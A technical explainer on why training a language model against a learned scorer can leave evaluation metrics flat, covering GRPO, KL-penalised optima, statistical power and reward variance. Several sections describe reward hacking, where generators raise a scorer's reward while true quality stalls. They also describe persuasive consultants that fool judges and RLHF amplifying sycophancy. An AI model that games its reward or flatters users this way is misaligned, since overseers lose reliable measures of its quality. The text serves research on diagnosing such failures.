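# When training a generator against a learned scorer leaves the evaluation metric unchanged: causes and diagnosis

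## What should happen when a generator is trained against a scorer?

Language models first learn by predicting the next word of existing text. Developers then commonly fine-tune them with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes outputs, each output gets a score, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. An exact check can supply the score for arithmetic or code, but no such check exists for a summary or an explanation, so a second learned model scores those. The model being trained is the generator, the model that grades its outputs is the scorer, and the score is the reward. A scorer may be a reward model, which has learned from human comparisons of outputs to return one number; a classifier, which returns the probability that an output belongs to some class; or a language model instructed to act as a judge.

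The metric is the number a developer uses to judge the result, and it often comes from the same kind of model as the scorer. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that scorers and evaluation metrics do the same job of grading generated text, though the scorer's grades are used to change the generator and the metric's to monitor it. Despite this similarity, training that raises the scorer's grades does not necessarily improve the metric.

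Training a generator against a learned scorer often improves the evaluation metric. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a 7-billion-parameter model trained against a learned reward model went from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Other runs finish without errors but leave the metric unchanged. Finding the reason requires knowing what should have happened at each step between the reward and the metric.

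### One training step

In this example, a generator writes explanations, and a classifier reads each one and returns a logit z. A logit is the logarithm of the odds, so z = 0 corresponds to a probability of one half. The classifier passes an explanation if z is above 0.

A step begins with sampling. For one prompt the generator writes a group of outputs (*DeepSeekMath* used 64), and the scorer grades every one. The training algorithm then converts the grades into advantages, which measure how much better each output did than some baseline. *DeepSeekMath* introduced a simple way to do this, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). With r for the scores in a group, output i receives the advantage

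Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r).

If four explanations score −1.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 0.8, their mean is −0.2 and their standard deviation is 0.74, so their advantages are −1.35, −0.41, 0.41 and 1.35. Lowering all four scores by 3.8 leaves the advantages unchanged, although none of the explanations then passes.

Training then updates the generator's parameters. For each output y to a prompt x, the gradient ∇ log p(y|x) gives the direction in which to move the parameters to make y more likely. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the general rule, called policy gradient, which multiplies this gradient by a number for how good the output was and moves the parameters accordingly. When that number is the advantage, outputs that score above their group's average become more likely and the others less likely. In GRPO, all tokens of an output (the word pieces from which the generator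 builds text) share the same advantage.

Subtracting a constant baseline from the scores doesn't change the expected gradient. Probabilities sum to one, so ∇ log p(y|x) averages to zero over the generator's own outputs, and so does any constant multiple of it. The generator can therefore learn only from score differences between outputs to the same prompt. If one prompt gets uniformly high scores and another uniformly low ones, the gap between them contributes no learning signal.

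A single training step changes the generator little. *DeepSeekMath*, for example, used a learning rate of 0.000001 and one update per round of sampling. Over many steps and prompts, though, higher-scoring kinds of output should make up a growing share of what the generator writes, and the average score on new prompts should rise.

Clipping and a KL penalty are both designed to limit how far training moves the generator. GRPO takes clipping from an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Once a sampled token's probability has changed by more than a set fraction in the direction its advantage favours, clipping removes the incentive to change it further in the current round. The KL penalty is based on the KL divergence KL(p‖p₀), which is the average of log p − log p₀ over outputs from the current generator p, where p₀ is the generator before training. The divergence is zero when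 p and p₀ are the same and grows as they become more different. The training objective subtracts it with a weight β, which was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*. PPO usually subtracts the penalty from the reward itself, while GRPO adds it as a separate term in the loss. Lambert notes that many recent set-ups for training reasoning omit the penalty.

### Which metric stayed still?

The numbers that developers watch fall into kinds that respond quite differently to the same training run.

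A score metric measures how highly the scorer rates the outputs. Two examples are the mean logit and the pass rate, which is the share of explanations with z above 0. Training directly optimises the scorer's ratings, so if the mean logit does not rise on the training prompts, the optimisation has failed. An unchanged pass rate is weaker evidence of failure, because logits can rise a long way without crossing 0.

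An accuracy metric measures how often the scorer's verdicts on the generator's text match the labels. The training step does not optimize this. Suppose that of 100 explanations the scorer passes 42, of which 29 are sound, and fails 58, of which 41 are unsound, so 70 of its verdicts are correct. After the generator is trained, the scorer passes 80, of which 60 are sound, and fails 20, of which 10 are unsound. The pass rate has nearly doubled and the number of sound explanations has risen from 46 to 70, but accuracy is still 70%.

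*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports an experimental example of this. Arnesen and colleagues trained a "consultant", a model that argues for an assigned answer to a reading-comprehension question, to convince a judge that could not see the story. The assigned answer was wrong half the time. Training raised the rate at which the judge sided with the consultant from 36% to 50%, but the judge became no more accurate. If the judge believes the consultant with frequency a when the consultant is right and b when it is wrong, the judge's accuracy is ½a + ½(1 − b). Accuracy therefore stays the same when training raises a and b equally, and improves only when a − b increases. When Arnesen and colleagues instead trained two copies of a model to argue against each other, judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points.

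Accuracy can also fall while scores rise. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), more persuasive consultants made their judges less accurate. Sometimes an unchanged accuracy metric is a good result. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) treats stable judge performance under reinforcement learning as a point in debate's favour. Scores can also rise without better classification when the generator itself must produce the label. In *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026), a model wrote its reasoning and then a classification. Adding a judge's grade to the reward improved what the judge looked at, raising its score from 3.44 to 3.72 on a dataset of conference reviews, but macro-F1, a measure of how well the classifications matched the true labels, stayed about the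 same.

The remaining possibility is a separate evaluator, a second scorer or a set of human labels that played no part in training. It tests whether the gains appear when something other than the training scorer measures them. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) reports that models trained on one judge's rewards kept their lead over every baseline when graded by a different judge, unseen in training. Arnesen and colleagues had a second, untrained judge grade all their checkpoints and found both outcomes. Win rates under the two judges correlated at 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants. The consultants' style had also become worse, with 70% fewer quotations from the story than at the start, though noise makes this trend barely significant. They seem to have learned what convinced one particular judge. If a separate evaluator shows no change, the generator may have learned nothing, or it may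 have learned something that only the training scorer rewards.

### The contrast with reward hacking

That last case is close to a better-known failure, reward hacking, in which the reward goes up while true quality stalls or falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the standard early experiments, which optimised against a "proxy" reward model and measured the result with a "gold" one that stood in for the ground truth. As optimisation went on, the proxy score kept improving, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

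Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trace two failures to separate properties of the scorer. Accuracy, the share of output pairs that the scorer ranks correctly, determines whether the directions it favours are good ones, so low accuracy makes reward hacking more likely. Reward variance, the spread of its scores across the outputs that the generator is likely to write for a prompt, determines how steep the objective is. When the variance is low, the objective is so flat that the generator hardly changes, even if the scorer ranks every pair correctly.

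Reward hacking requires an optimiser that works, so a flat mean score on the training prompts is evidence against it. A separate evaluator's score can stay flat during reward hacking, so it needs to be read alongside the training reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes training a generator on medical and science questions, with a language model scoring each answer against a checklist for that question. With a weak scorer, GPT-4o-mini, the training reward rose sharply, while the grade from a panel of three stronger judges improved much less and levelled off. In the medical run, among the checklist items that the scorer had newly credited since the previous checkpoint, the share that all three panel judges rejected rose from 39% to 65%. A developer who plotted only the later part of the panel's curve would have seen a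 flat metric even though the generator was still changing.

With a stronger scorer, the training reward and the panel's grade rose together. But judges who graded without the checklist still preferred the untrained model, so whether the run counted as progress depended on the evaluator. An evaluator that shares the scorer's biases may also miss reward hacking. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted biases in the scorer, such as favoring self-praise, and found the usual divergence between biased and clean reward. Some of the affected models still lost very little on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark graded by a language model. The paper tentatively attributes this to the grader having similar biases.

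### What the objective asks for

How far should a given metric move if training succeeds? There is a short formula for this, and it follows from the KL-penalised objective. For one prompt, the objective for a candidate generator p is

J(p) = Eₚ[r] − β · KL(p‖p₀),

where Eₚ is the average over outputs from p. Now define a reweighted version of the starting distribution,

pᵦ(y) = p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = E₀[exp(r/β)].

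Z only makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(y) = β · (log pᵦ(y) − log p₀(y)) + β · log Z. Put this in place of r in the objective and the terms in log p₀ cancel, which leaves

J(p) = β · log Z − β · KL(p‖pᵦ).

The first part does not depend on p. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when p equals pᵦ. The optimal generator is therefore pᵦ, which is the starting generator with each output's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Dymetman (2026) derives the result similarly in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces it to statistical physics and control theory, and describes the language-model literature as having largely rediscovered it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the starting generator as a prior, the reward as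 evidence, and the optimum as the posterior. An output with zero probability under the prior therefore has zero probability under the posterior, whatever its reward.

Let m(y) be any quantity measured on a single output, such as the logit, a 1 for a pass and a 0 for a fail, or a grade from a separate evaluator. Its average at the optimum is E₀[m · exp(r/β)] / Z. Subtract the starting average E₀[m] and, because Z is itself the average of exp(r/β), the difference is a covariance:

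Eᵦ[m] − E₀[m] = Cov₀(m, exp(r/β)) / Z.

When the rewards for a prompt differ by little compared with β, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β and Z is close to 1. To first order, then,

change in m ≈ Cov₀(m, r) / β.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves both versions, where β is the inverse of the KL weight. Its m is agreement with a user's false belief. In the experiments, the reward gap between answers that agreed with the user and answers that corrected them predicted which way the trained model would drift. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) gives the same identity with true reward as m.

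The covariance is calculated over outputs to one prompt, but the reported metric is averaged over prompts. Increases in m on prompts where m and r are positively correlated can therefore cancel decreases on prompts where they are negatively correlated. The formula also requires m to be defined for each output, as it is for accuracy, where m is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. F1 and AUC are defined only over a set of outputs, so the formula doesn't apply to them directly, though it does apply to the counts used to compute F1.

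### Reasons for a zero

A covariance is the product of a correlation and two standard deviations, so the first-order change is

corr(m, r) · sd(m) · sd(r) / β.

If the metric should have moved and did not, one of these quantities is a natural suspect.

- sd(r) may be close to zero. The scorer gives nearly the same score to everything that the generator writes for a prompt. No metric moves then, the mean score included, and Razin and colleagues show that the gradient shrinks along with the variance.
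- corr(m, r) may be close to zero. The scores differ, but the differences are noise or reflect some quality that m does not measure. With the score itself as m the correlation is 1 by definition, so this cause can hold a separate evaluator still and cannot hold the mean score still.
- sd(m) may be close to zero. The metric is flat where the outputs lie, as a pass rate is when every output fails by a wide margin.
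- m may be the wrong quantity, for instance because the labels behind it carry a systematic error. An accuracy metric is often a wrong m in a different sense: its covariance with the reward is positive only if the scorer is right more often about outputs that it scores highly, and there may be no reason to expect that.
- β may be too large for the spread of the rewards. Only the ratio matters here, since doubling both the rewards and β leaves the optimum as it was.

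Reward hacking fits the same scheme. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) shows that as the reweighting gets stronger, the average of any quantity changes at a rate equal to that quantity's covariance with the reward under the current distribution. The reward's covariance with itself is its variance, so the average reward rises whenever scores differ. True quality's covariance with the reward need not be positive, so average quality can stay flat or fall while the average reward rises.

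The first-order version is limited because it uses only the distribution at the start of training. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which the change reverses sign under strong optimisation, because a few rare outputs with extremely high reward come to dominate the exponential weights. The direction of the change depends on the average relation between m and r when the adjustment is small, but on the outputs with the highest reward when it is large.

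### The optimum is not the path

The formula describes where the objective is highest, but a training run may not get there. Training takes a limited number of steps from noisy samples, with clipping, and through a network in which raising the probability of one output changes that of many others. Shapira and colleagues say that algorithms such as PPO approximate the optimum when they run near convergence on a flexible enough model, but many runs stop well before that. With no KL penalty, β is zero and the optimum is to always produce the highest-scoring output. The formula then gives no useful estimate of the size of the change, which depends instead on the learning rate and number of steps.

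The optimum can be estimated without any training. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) approximates it by drawing responses from the untrained model and weighting them by the exponential of their scores. The paper calls this reweighting an idealised form of KL-penalised reinforcement learning. Best-of-n, which samples n outputs from the unchanged generator and keeps the highest-scoring one, is even closer to what is done in practice. Shapira and colleagues also derive a covariance formula for best-of-n, with a power of each output's reward rank in place of the exponential. This formula is exact because best-of-n has no optimiser that could fall short of the optimum.

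### Two generators, one near the threshold and one far from it

Suppose that, for one prompt, the explanation classifier gives the generator's explanations logits z that are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and that the reward is z itself. In the near case the mean is −0.2, and about 42% of explanations pass. In the far case the mean is −4, and about 3 in 100,000 pass.

Multiplying a normal density with mean μ and standard deviation 1 by exp(z/β) and rescaling gives a normal density with mean μ + 1/β and the same standard deviation. The optimum therefore shifts the mean logit by exactly 1/β. The covariance formula gives the same shift, because the variance of z is 1. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 is half the squared distance between their means, so here it is 1/(2β²).

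| β | Shift in mean logit | KL cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.04 | 25 | 312.5 |

For the same β, both generators gain the same amount in mean logit regardless of where their logits start, and they would produce the same advantages in GRPO. But to reach the threshold, the mean logit must rise by 0.2 in the near case and by 4 in the far case, so the far case requires 400 times the KL divergence.

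The table's last row shows how idealised this is. With the β of 0.04 from *DeepSeekMath*, training would produce explanations that score 25 standard deviations above the starting mean. Under a normal distribution, such explanations have a probability below one in 10¹³⁰, and quite possibly nobody could write one. Real logits have a ceiling, and their spread tends to change as the generator changes. With so small a β, the penalty would hardly restrain the generator before the run ended, so its final position would depend on the steps it had taken.

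## Did the metric really stay still?

A pass rate measured on a few hundred outputs is an estimate that varies from sample to sample, so a generator can improve while its measured pass rate stays the same or drops. Before looking for the cause of a flat metric, a developer needs to know how large a gain the evaluation could have missed.

### The gain that 500 outputs can detect

In the near case from the previous section, 42% of explanations pass. Suppose a developer draws 500 explanations from the untrained generator and 500 from the trained one, each for a different prompt. This sample size is realistic. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) describes training a generator to be less toxic and, at every step, scoring 500 held-out prompts with a toxicity classifier separate from the one that supplied the reward.

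The standard error of one pass rate is √(0.42 × 0.58 / 500), or 2.2 percentage points. The difference between two independent pass rates has a standard error √2 times as large, 3.1 points. By the usual 5% criterion, a difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of exceeding that line, the true difference must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it:

detectable gain = (1.96 + 0.84) × 3.1 ≈ 8.7 points.

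Smaller gains usually go unnoticed, and the number of outputs needed to find them grows with the inverse square of the gain.

| True gain (points) | Chance of a significant result with 500 outputs per model | Outputs per model for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 9,500 |
| 3 | 16% | 4,200 |
| 5 | 36% | 1,500 |
| 8.7 | 80% | 500 |

In the near case with β = 5, training that reaches the optimum raises the pass rate from 42% to 50%, and this evaluation would miss that gain more than one time in four. The mean logit is somewhat more sensitive. On the same 1,000 explanations, a shift of 0.18 in the mean logit has an 80% chance of being detected, while the pass rate needs a shift of 0.22 for the same chance. Switching to the mean logit increases sensitivity about as much as collecting 50% more outputs.

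The calculation assumes independent outputs. Ten explanations for each of 50 prompts also make 500, but explanations for an easy prompt tend to pass together. If verdicts on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, those 500 outputs estimate the pass rate only as precisely as 91 independent ones would. This is a problem when the two models get different prompts, but if they get the same ones, most of the variation in difficulty cancels out of the comparison.

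### Pairing by prompt

Suppose both generators answer the same 500 prompts once each, and their verdicts correlate at 0.5 across prompts. The standard error of the difference is then multiplied by √(1 − 0.5), which lowers it from 3.1 to 2.2 points, and the detectable gain falls from 8.7 to 6.2 points. Drawing five outputs per prompt from each generator lowers the detectable gain to 2.8 points, if training helps about equally on all prompts.

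Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked models yes/no questions about the order of people in a line, with each question phrased in two equivalent ways. They measured invariance, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer to both phrasings. For two models answering the same 1,800 questions, Jiang and Zhai estimate that the smallest detectable difference in invariance is about 3.7 points. Without pairing the two models' results by question, the formula above gives about 4.7.

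Pairing also shows which prompts changed. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compares training a model on mathematics with rewards from a learned judge against a control with random rewards. On the 500-problem MATH500 test, the judge-trained model gained 31 problems that the untrained model had never solved in four attempts, and lost 15. The model trained with random rewards gained 25 and lost 22. About as many problems changed with random rewards as with the judge's, so change alone isn't evidence of learning. But the judge-trained model had a larger imbalance between gains and losses, and chance alone would produce one that large only about 3% of the time.

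Changes that balance out in the metric can also hide an important change in the outputs. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a study of deployed AI agents whose accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 while the diversity of their outputs fell 6.5-fold.

### Differences between training runs

Scoring more test outputs measures one trained model more precisely, but it doesn't show what score another training run would produce. Changing only the random seed, which affects things like the outputs sampled during training and the order of the prompts, yields a different model with a different score.

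Jiang and Zhai trained a 9-billion-parameter model with three variants of GRPO, using two seeds for each. Changing only the seed moved invariance, averaged over twelve kinds of question that the model had not trained on, by 1.3 to 2.8 points. On one kind, questions about who is in front of whom, the two seeds of one variant scored 73.3% and 67.3%. Adding a bonus for consistent answers raised average invariance by 1.8 points with the first seed (95% interval 1.4 to 2.3), but by only 0.2 points with the second. The interval was correct for the two models compared but did not include the variation between seeds, so Jiang and Zhai do not claim a consistent improvement.

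Two runs that differ by d points suggest a standard deviation of roughly d/√2, so these results point to a seed-to-seed standard deviation of 0.9 to 2.0 points. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, works with a much larger one, about 5 points. For comparing two training methods, with a seed-to-seed standard deviation s and a true difference Δ, the book gives the standard formula

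runs per method ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2s² / Δ².

At s = 5, detecting a 5-point difference requires 16 runs of each method, a 3-point difference 44, and a 2-point difference about 99. At s = 2, the numbers are 3, 7 and 16. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on s, which few developers have measured. Verma's figure comes from one author's small-scale runs, and Jiang and Zhai's from pairs of seeds. Both sets of runs used rewards computed by a program, so neither figure measures the spread under a learned scorer. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) offers indirect evidence about that spread. In its experiments, the final reward-model score did not rise or fall steadily with distance from the starting generator, which the paper attributes to substantial noise in training.

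Comparing a trained generator with its untrained starting point takes fewer training runs, because the starting point has no seed variation. The variance of the difference is e² + s²/S, where e is the standard error from sampling outputs and S is the number of training runs. The following table uses the near case with 500 shared prompts and a correlation of 0.5, and treats s as known, at 2 points.

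| Design | Standard error (points) | Detectable gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One run, one output per prompt | 3.0 | 8.3 |
| One run, five outputs per prompt | 2.2 | 6.2 |
| Five runs, one output per prompt from each, five from the untrained generator | 1.3 | 3.7 |

The last two designs grade the same number of outputs, but the one that spreads them over five runs can detect much smaller gains. With a single run, the detectable gain cannot fall below 5.6 points, however many test outputs are graded. That limit applies to claims about the training method. A developer who only wants to know whether one checkpoint improved can leave s out.

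### What a flat result excludes

Suppose 210 of 500 explanations passed before training and 215 of 500 passed after it, with no pairing. The pass rate rose by 1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from about −5 to +7. "No significant change" is accurate, but it is more informative to say that the data are compatible with a gain of up to about 7 points and rule out a larger one.

Jiang and Zhai report a tighter result for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. Training on other kinds of ordering question changed invariance on the in-front-of questions by −0.4 points, with an interval from −3.5 to +2.5. This excludes a gain above 2.5 points for that model on that test. Reinforcement learning raised the same measure from 57.3% to 73.3%, so the test could detect a gain.

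Ruling out a small gain takes as many outputs as detecting one. If training changes nothing, the interval's upper end has an even chance of falling below 2 points with about 4,700 unpaired outputs per model, and an 80% chance with about 9,500. A smaller evaluation often supports only a weaker conclusion. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* compares its judge with another design and finds that both improve the generator, but calls the comparison between them "unresolved" rather than a tie.

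The size of the gain we need to rule out depends on how much gain was available. If every prompt resembled the near case, keeping the best of four explanations from the untrained generator would raise the pass rate by 47 points, from 42% to 89%. An interval ending at +7 would then be enough to conclude that training captured very little of what simple selection could provide. If best-of-four added only 3 points, the same interval would not be enough to tell whether training had captured that gain.

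### Decoding, truncation and answer extraction

Larger samples do not help if the evaluation measures the wrong thing. Verma trained a 14-billion-parameter model and tested it on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Accuracy rose from 10.0% to 26.7% under greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable next token. But it fell from 45.8% to 22.2% with thinking mode on, where the model writes out long reasoning before answering. Verma attributes most of the greedy gain to extracting answers from single attempts rather than to better reasoning.

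This reversal is better evidence that training harmed the model in thinking mode than that it helped under greedy decoding. The greedy gain is five of AIME 2024's 30 problems. Even if the trained model still solved every problem it had solved before, a paired test would give p = 0.06. The loss in thinking mode is an average over four seeds, and Verma reports that it is larger than its confidence interval.

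Greedy decoding can also hide progress. If training raises the probability of a good opening word from 20% to 45% while a worse one stays at 50%, sampled outputs improve, but the greedy output still begins with the worse word. A developer who trains on sampled outputs and evaluates greedy ones may therefore see no change in the metric until the better word becomes the more likely one.

Length limits cause a similar problem, because training often makes outputs longer. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, mean response length on MATH500 grew from 837 to about 1,050 tokens, whether the rewards came from the judge or an answer key. The evaluation allowed 3,072 tokens and reported how many responses hit that limit. A limit of 1,024 would have fallen between the mean lengths before and after training, so it could have cancelled a real gain. The effect can be large. Jiang and Zhai gave one model 24,000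 tokens for thinking, and it correctly answered at least 99.6% of the questions it finished, but its accuracy over all questions was 87.0% on one phrasing and 79.1% on the other. The explanation classifier also has an input limit, so improvements beyond the last token it reads cannot affect its score.

Answer extraction can also make a metric unreadable. Verma's first evaluation of another trained model used a 512-token limit and a loose answer-extraction rule, and the model appeared broken. A corrected evaluation, which also turned thinking mode off, gave 90.5%, against 89.5% for the untrained model. On about 200 problems, that difference is a third of a standard error, and a model already at 89.5% had little room to improve. Even a seemingly adequate evaluation may be hard to reproduce. Two evaluations of the same search-agent checkpoint, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages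 of about 30.8% and 23.1%, and the book does not resolve the conflict.

A developer may also stop training too early to see the metric change. In one of Verma's runs, validation accuracy was 1.2% at the start, 5.0% after 10 steps and 29.7% after 20. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, the runs with informative rewards separated from the random-reward run only after about 20 of 100 steps.

### Published flat results

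A clean published example would be a run that trained a generator by reinforcement learning against a learned scorer, left that scorer's own metric flat within a stated margin, and tested the reason. A limited search turned up no such study. That is weak evidence that the outcome is rare, since unsuccessful runs often go unpublished. (A controlled null result for a web agent, discussed later, concerns the training set-up.)

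The metric changed least under preference tuning. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, to a model that both answers questions about images and generates images. It scored the generated images with CLIPScore, a learned metric of how well an image matches its caption. Seven training variants changed the score by between −0.18 and +0.15 points, all less than 0.05 standard deviations. The same kind of training improved question answering by 0.24 standard deviations. The score changed by only −0.13 points even when the model was trained on generation alone, which suggests that interference between the two tasks isn't the whole cause.

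The precision of this result is harder to judge. The 600 measurements combine three seeds, and generation was nearly deterministic. If the seeds produced almost the same images, the effective sample is much smaller than 600. DPO also does not use a scorer to grade new outputs during training, so this is a flat learned metric without the training loop described in the previous section. Another metric in the paper, F1 on a set of yes/no questions, could not have shown progress because every model, including the untrained one, answered "no" throughout and scored zero.

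The closest reinforcement learning case to an unchanged metric is a small gain. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) used PPO to train a small dialogue model against several rewards. The reward from a language-model judge rose by only about 0.5 on a 0-to-5 scale, early in training, and a reward for semantic similarity improved modestly. The paper reports occasional instability during PPO, which might have limited the gains, but the scorer might also have given little guidance, and we can't tell which from the reward curves alone.

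Two more studies found flat results on measures other than the training reward. *RewardBench 2* (2025) used PPO to train a generator against many reward models, then tested it on downstream tasks. The starting generator averaged 54.1, and the best PPO run beat a comparable DPO model at 60.3, so the set-up could produce gains. But when the reward model came from a different base model than the generator, even reward models with top benchmark scores often failed to help. The experiments varied the reward model's origin and training prompts, so they tested this mismatch directly, but they didn't establish why it has this effect.

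In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), adding 5 million new prompts to a PPO run brought no improvement. This null result applies only to the extra prompts, not to training as a whole. When the researchers examined the reward scores and read the outputs, they found that many of the highest-scoring outputs came from reward hacking and were worse than the reference answers. They then designed a method that selects prompts with lower reward scores. The inspection supports reward hacking as the explanation, but a better run on the selected prompts would not prove it, because low-scoring prompts may also be harder and leave the generator more to learn.

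## Does the scorer tell the generator's own outputs apart?

If the evaluation could have detected a worthwhile gain but the metric did not change, the simplest explanation is that the scorer gave about the same score to everything the generator was likely to write. In that case, sd(r) was close to zero, and training had almost no differences in score to learn from.

Suppose a scorer gives four explanations scores of 0.7001, 0.7002, 0.7003 and 0.7004, in the correct order of quality. Its accuracy is 100%, but its reward variance (half the average squared difference between two randomly drawn scores) is about 0.00000001. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate scorer is always optimal for best-of-n, so best-of-n would work well with this one. But a plain policy-gradient step would hardly change the generator.

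### Why the gradient shrinks with the spread of the scores

For one prompt, the expected policy gradient is the average of (r − r̄) · ∇ log p(y|x) over the generator's own outputs, where r̄ is their mean reward. If the scorer gives these outputs nearly equal rewards, every term is small.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, turned this into a bound. For rewards between −1 and 1,

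‖∇ Eₚ[r]‖ ≤ 6 · L · γ · sd(r)^(2/3).

Here L is the output length in tokens, and γ is the largest effect that a small change in the network's parameters can have on its next-token scores. Neither depends on the reward, so reducing sd(r) by a factor of 1,000 lowers the upper bound on the gradient by a factor of 100.

The proof splits the outputs at a distance c from the mean reward. Outputs further away than c can each contribute a lot, but Chebyshev's inequality limits their total probability to sd(r)²/c², so together they contribute at most 4Lγ · sd(r)²/c². The other outputs have rewards within c of the mean, so together they contribute at most 2Lγ · c. Choosing c = sd(r)^(2/3) makes both terms proportional to sd(r)^(2/3), and their sum is the bound.

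A shorter argument gives a tighter bound. The length of ∇ log p(y|x) is at most 2Lγ, so the length of the gradient is at most 2Lγ times the average distance between a reward and r̄. That average distance is at most sd(r), which gives ‖∇ Eₚ[r]‖ ≤ 2Lγ · sd(r). Both results are upper bounds, so a wide spread of rewards allows a large gradient but doesn't guarantee one.

Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this limit, because its gradient generally stays large as long as the model gives the example answer a low probability, regardless of how the model's other outputs would have scored.

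Poor sampling could also explain slow learning, since a generator that never samples a good output can't learn from one. To rule this out, Razin and colleagues used small classification networks with only a few possible labels, which let them calculate the exact gradient. They trained each network to spread its probability over several labels per example, then applied reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for one correct label and −1 for every other. The network learned quickly if it already gave the correct label some probability. Otherwise, nearly all its outputs received −1, and it failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time. Supervised fine-tuning on the same examples soon reached the maximum reward.

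The same 2023 work looked for the problem in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation tasks whose rewards are either fixed metrics or learned models. In three of the tasks, many prompts had a low mean reward and almost no spread in reward across outputs. The untrained models often continued the prompt instead of doing the task, so their outputs scored about equally badly. On NarrativeQA, a question-answering task, a prompt's initial reward spread correlated at 0.48 with how much reinforcement learning changed its mean reward, but at only 0.05 with how much supervised fine-tuning did. These correlations alone do not establish a cause, but they agree with the classification experiments.

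### An accurate scorer can be a slow teacher

A small gradient at the start does not prove that training will be slow, because the gradient might grow after a few steps. Razin and colleagues excluded this possibility in 2025 by showing that the higher derivatives of the objective shrink along with the gradient. The time needed to raise a prompt's average reward by a given amount is at least a constant times

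(average reward variance over the training prompts)^(−1/3).

The theorem covers any reward a developer might measure, including the ground truth, not just the training reward. The exponent makes the guarantee fairly weak, since cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 implies only that training takes at least ten times as long. The true slowdown may be much greater. For a simple linear model, the 2023 work had already proved that training time grows at least as fast as 1/variance.

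A second theorem shows that a more accurate scorer doesn't always train the generator faster. For any starting generator, there is a perfectly accurate scorer under which the ground-truth reward rises arbitrarily slowly, and an almost completely inaccurate one under which it rises fast. The inaccurate scorer works because it gives one good output a far higher score than the rest, even though it ranks nearly all other pairs in the wrong order. The proof assumes a simplified generator with a separate parameter for every output. It establishes only that such scorers exist, so inaccurate scorers may still usually train generators poorly.

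### Six reward models for one generator

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, on example answers. ArmoRM, a public reward model, served as the ground truth in place of human judgement. They then trained five reward models on output pairs that ArmoRM had labelled. The share of prompts with on-policy pairs, meaning pairs of outputs from the Pythia generator itself, was 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% across the five models. The remaining prompts had pairs from an existing dataset. A sixth scorer used ArmoRM's own scores, compressed so that they differed less but kept their order.

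The researchers normalised all the scorers to a common scale, because doubling every score would otherwise quadruple the variance. They trained the generator against each scorer in three runs of six epochs each (passes through the prompts). They used RLOO, which subtracts the mean reward of the other outputs in the group and does not divide by the standard deviation.

| Scorer | Reward variance | Accuracy on the generator's outputs | Accuracy on the dataset's outputs |
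|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% on-policy | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% on-policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% on-policy | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% on-policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed ground truth | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training the reward models on the generator's own outputs made them better at telling those outputs apart but less accurate on the dataset's outputs. A developer who chose among the five trained models by accuracy on the dataset would have picked the one with the lowest variance.

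After one epoch, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the rise in the training reward and at 0.83 with the rise in the ground-truth reward. Accuracy on the generator's outputs correlated negatively with both, at −0.76 and −0.28. Much of this negative correlation comes from the compressed scorer, which had perfect accuracy but under which the ground-truth reward rose significantly more slowly than under less accurate scorers. Among the five trained models, variance and accuracy on the generator's outputs rise and fall together, so their effects can be separated only by using the compressed scorer.

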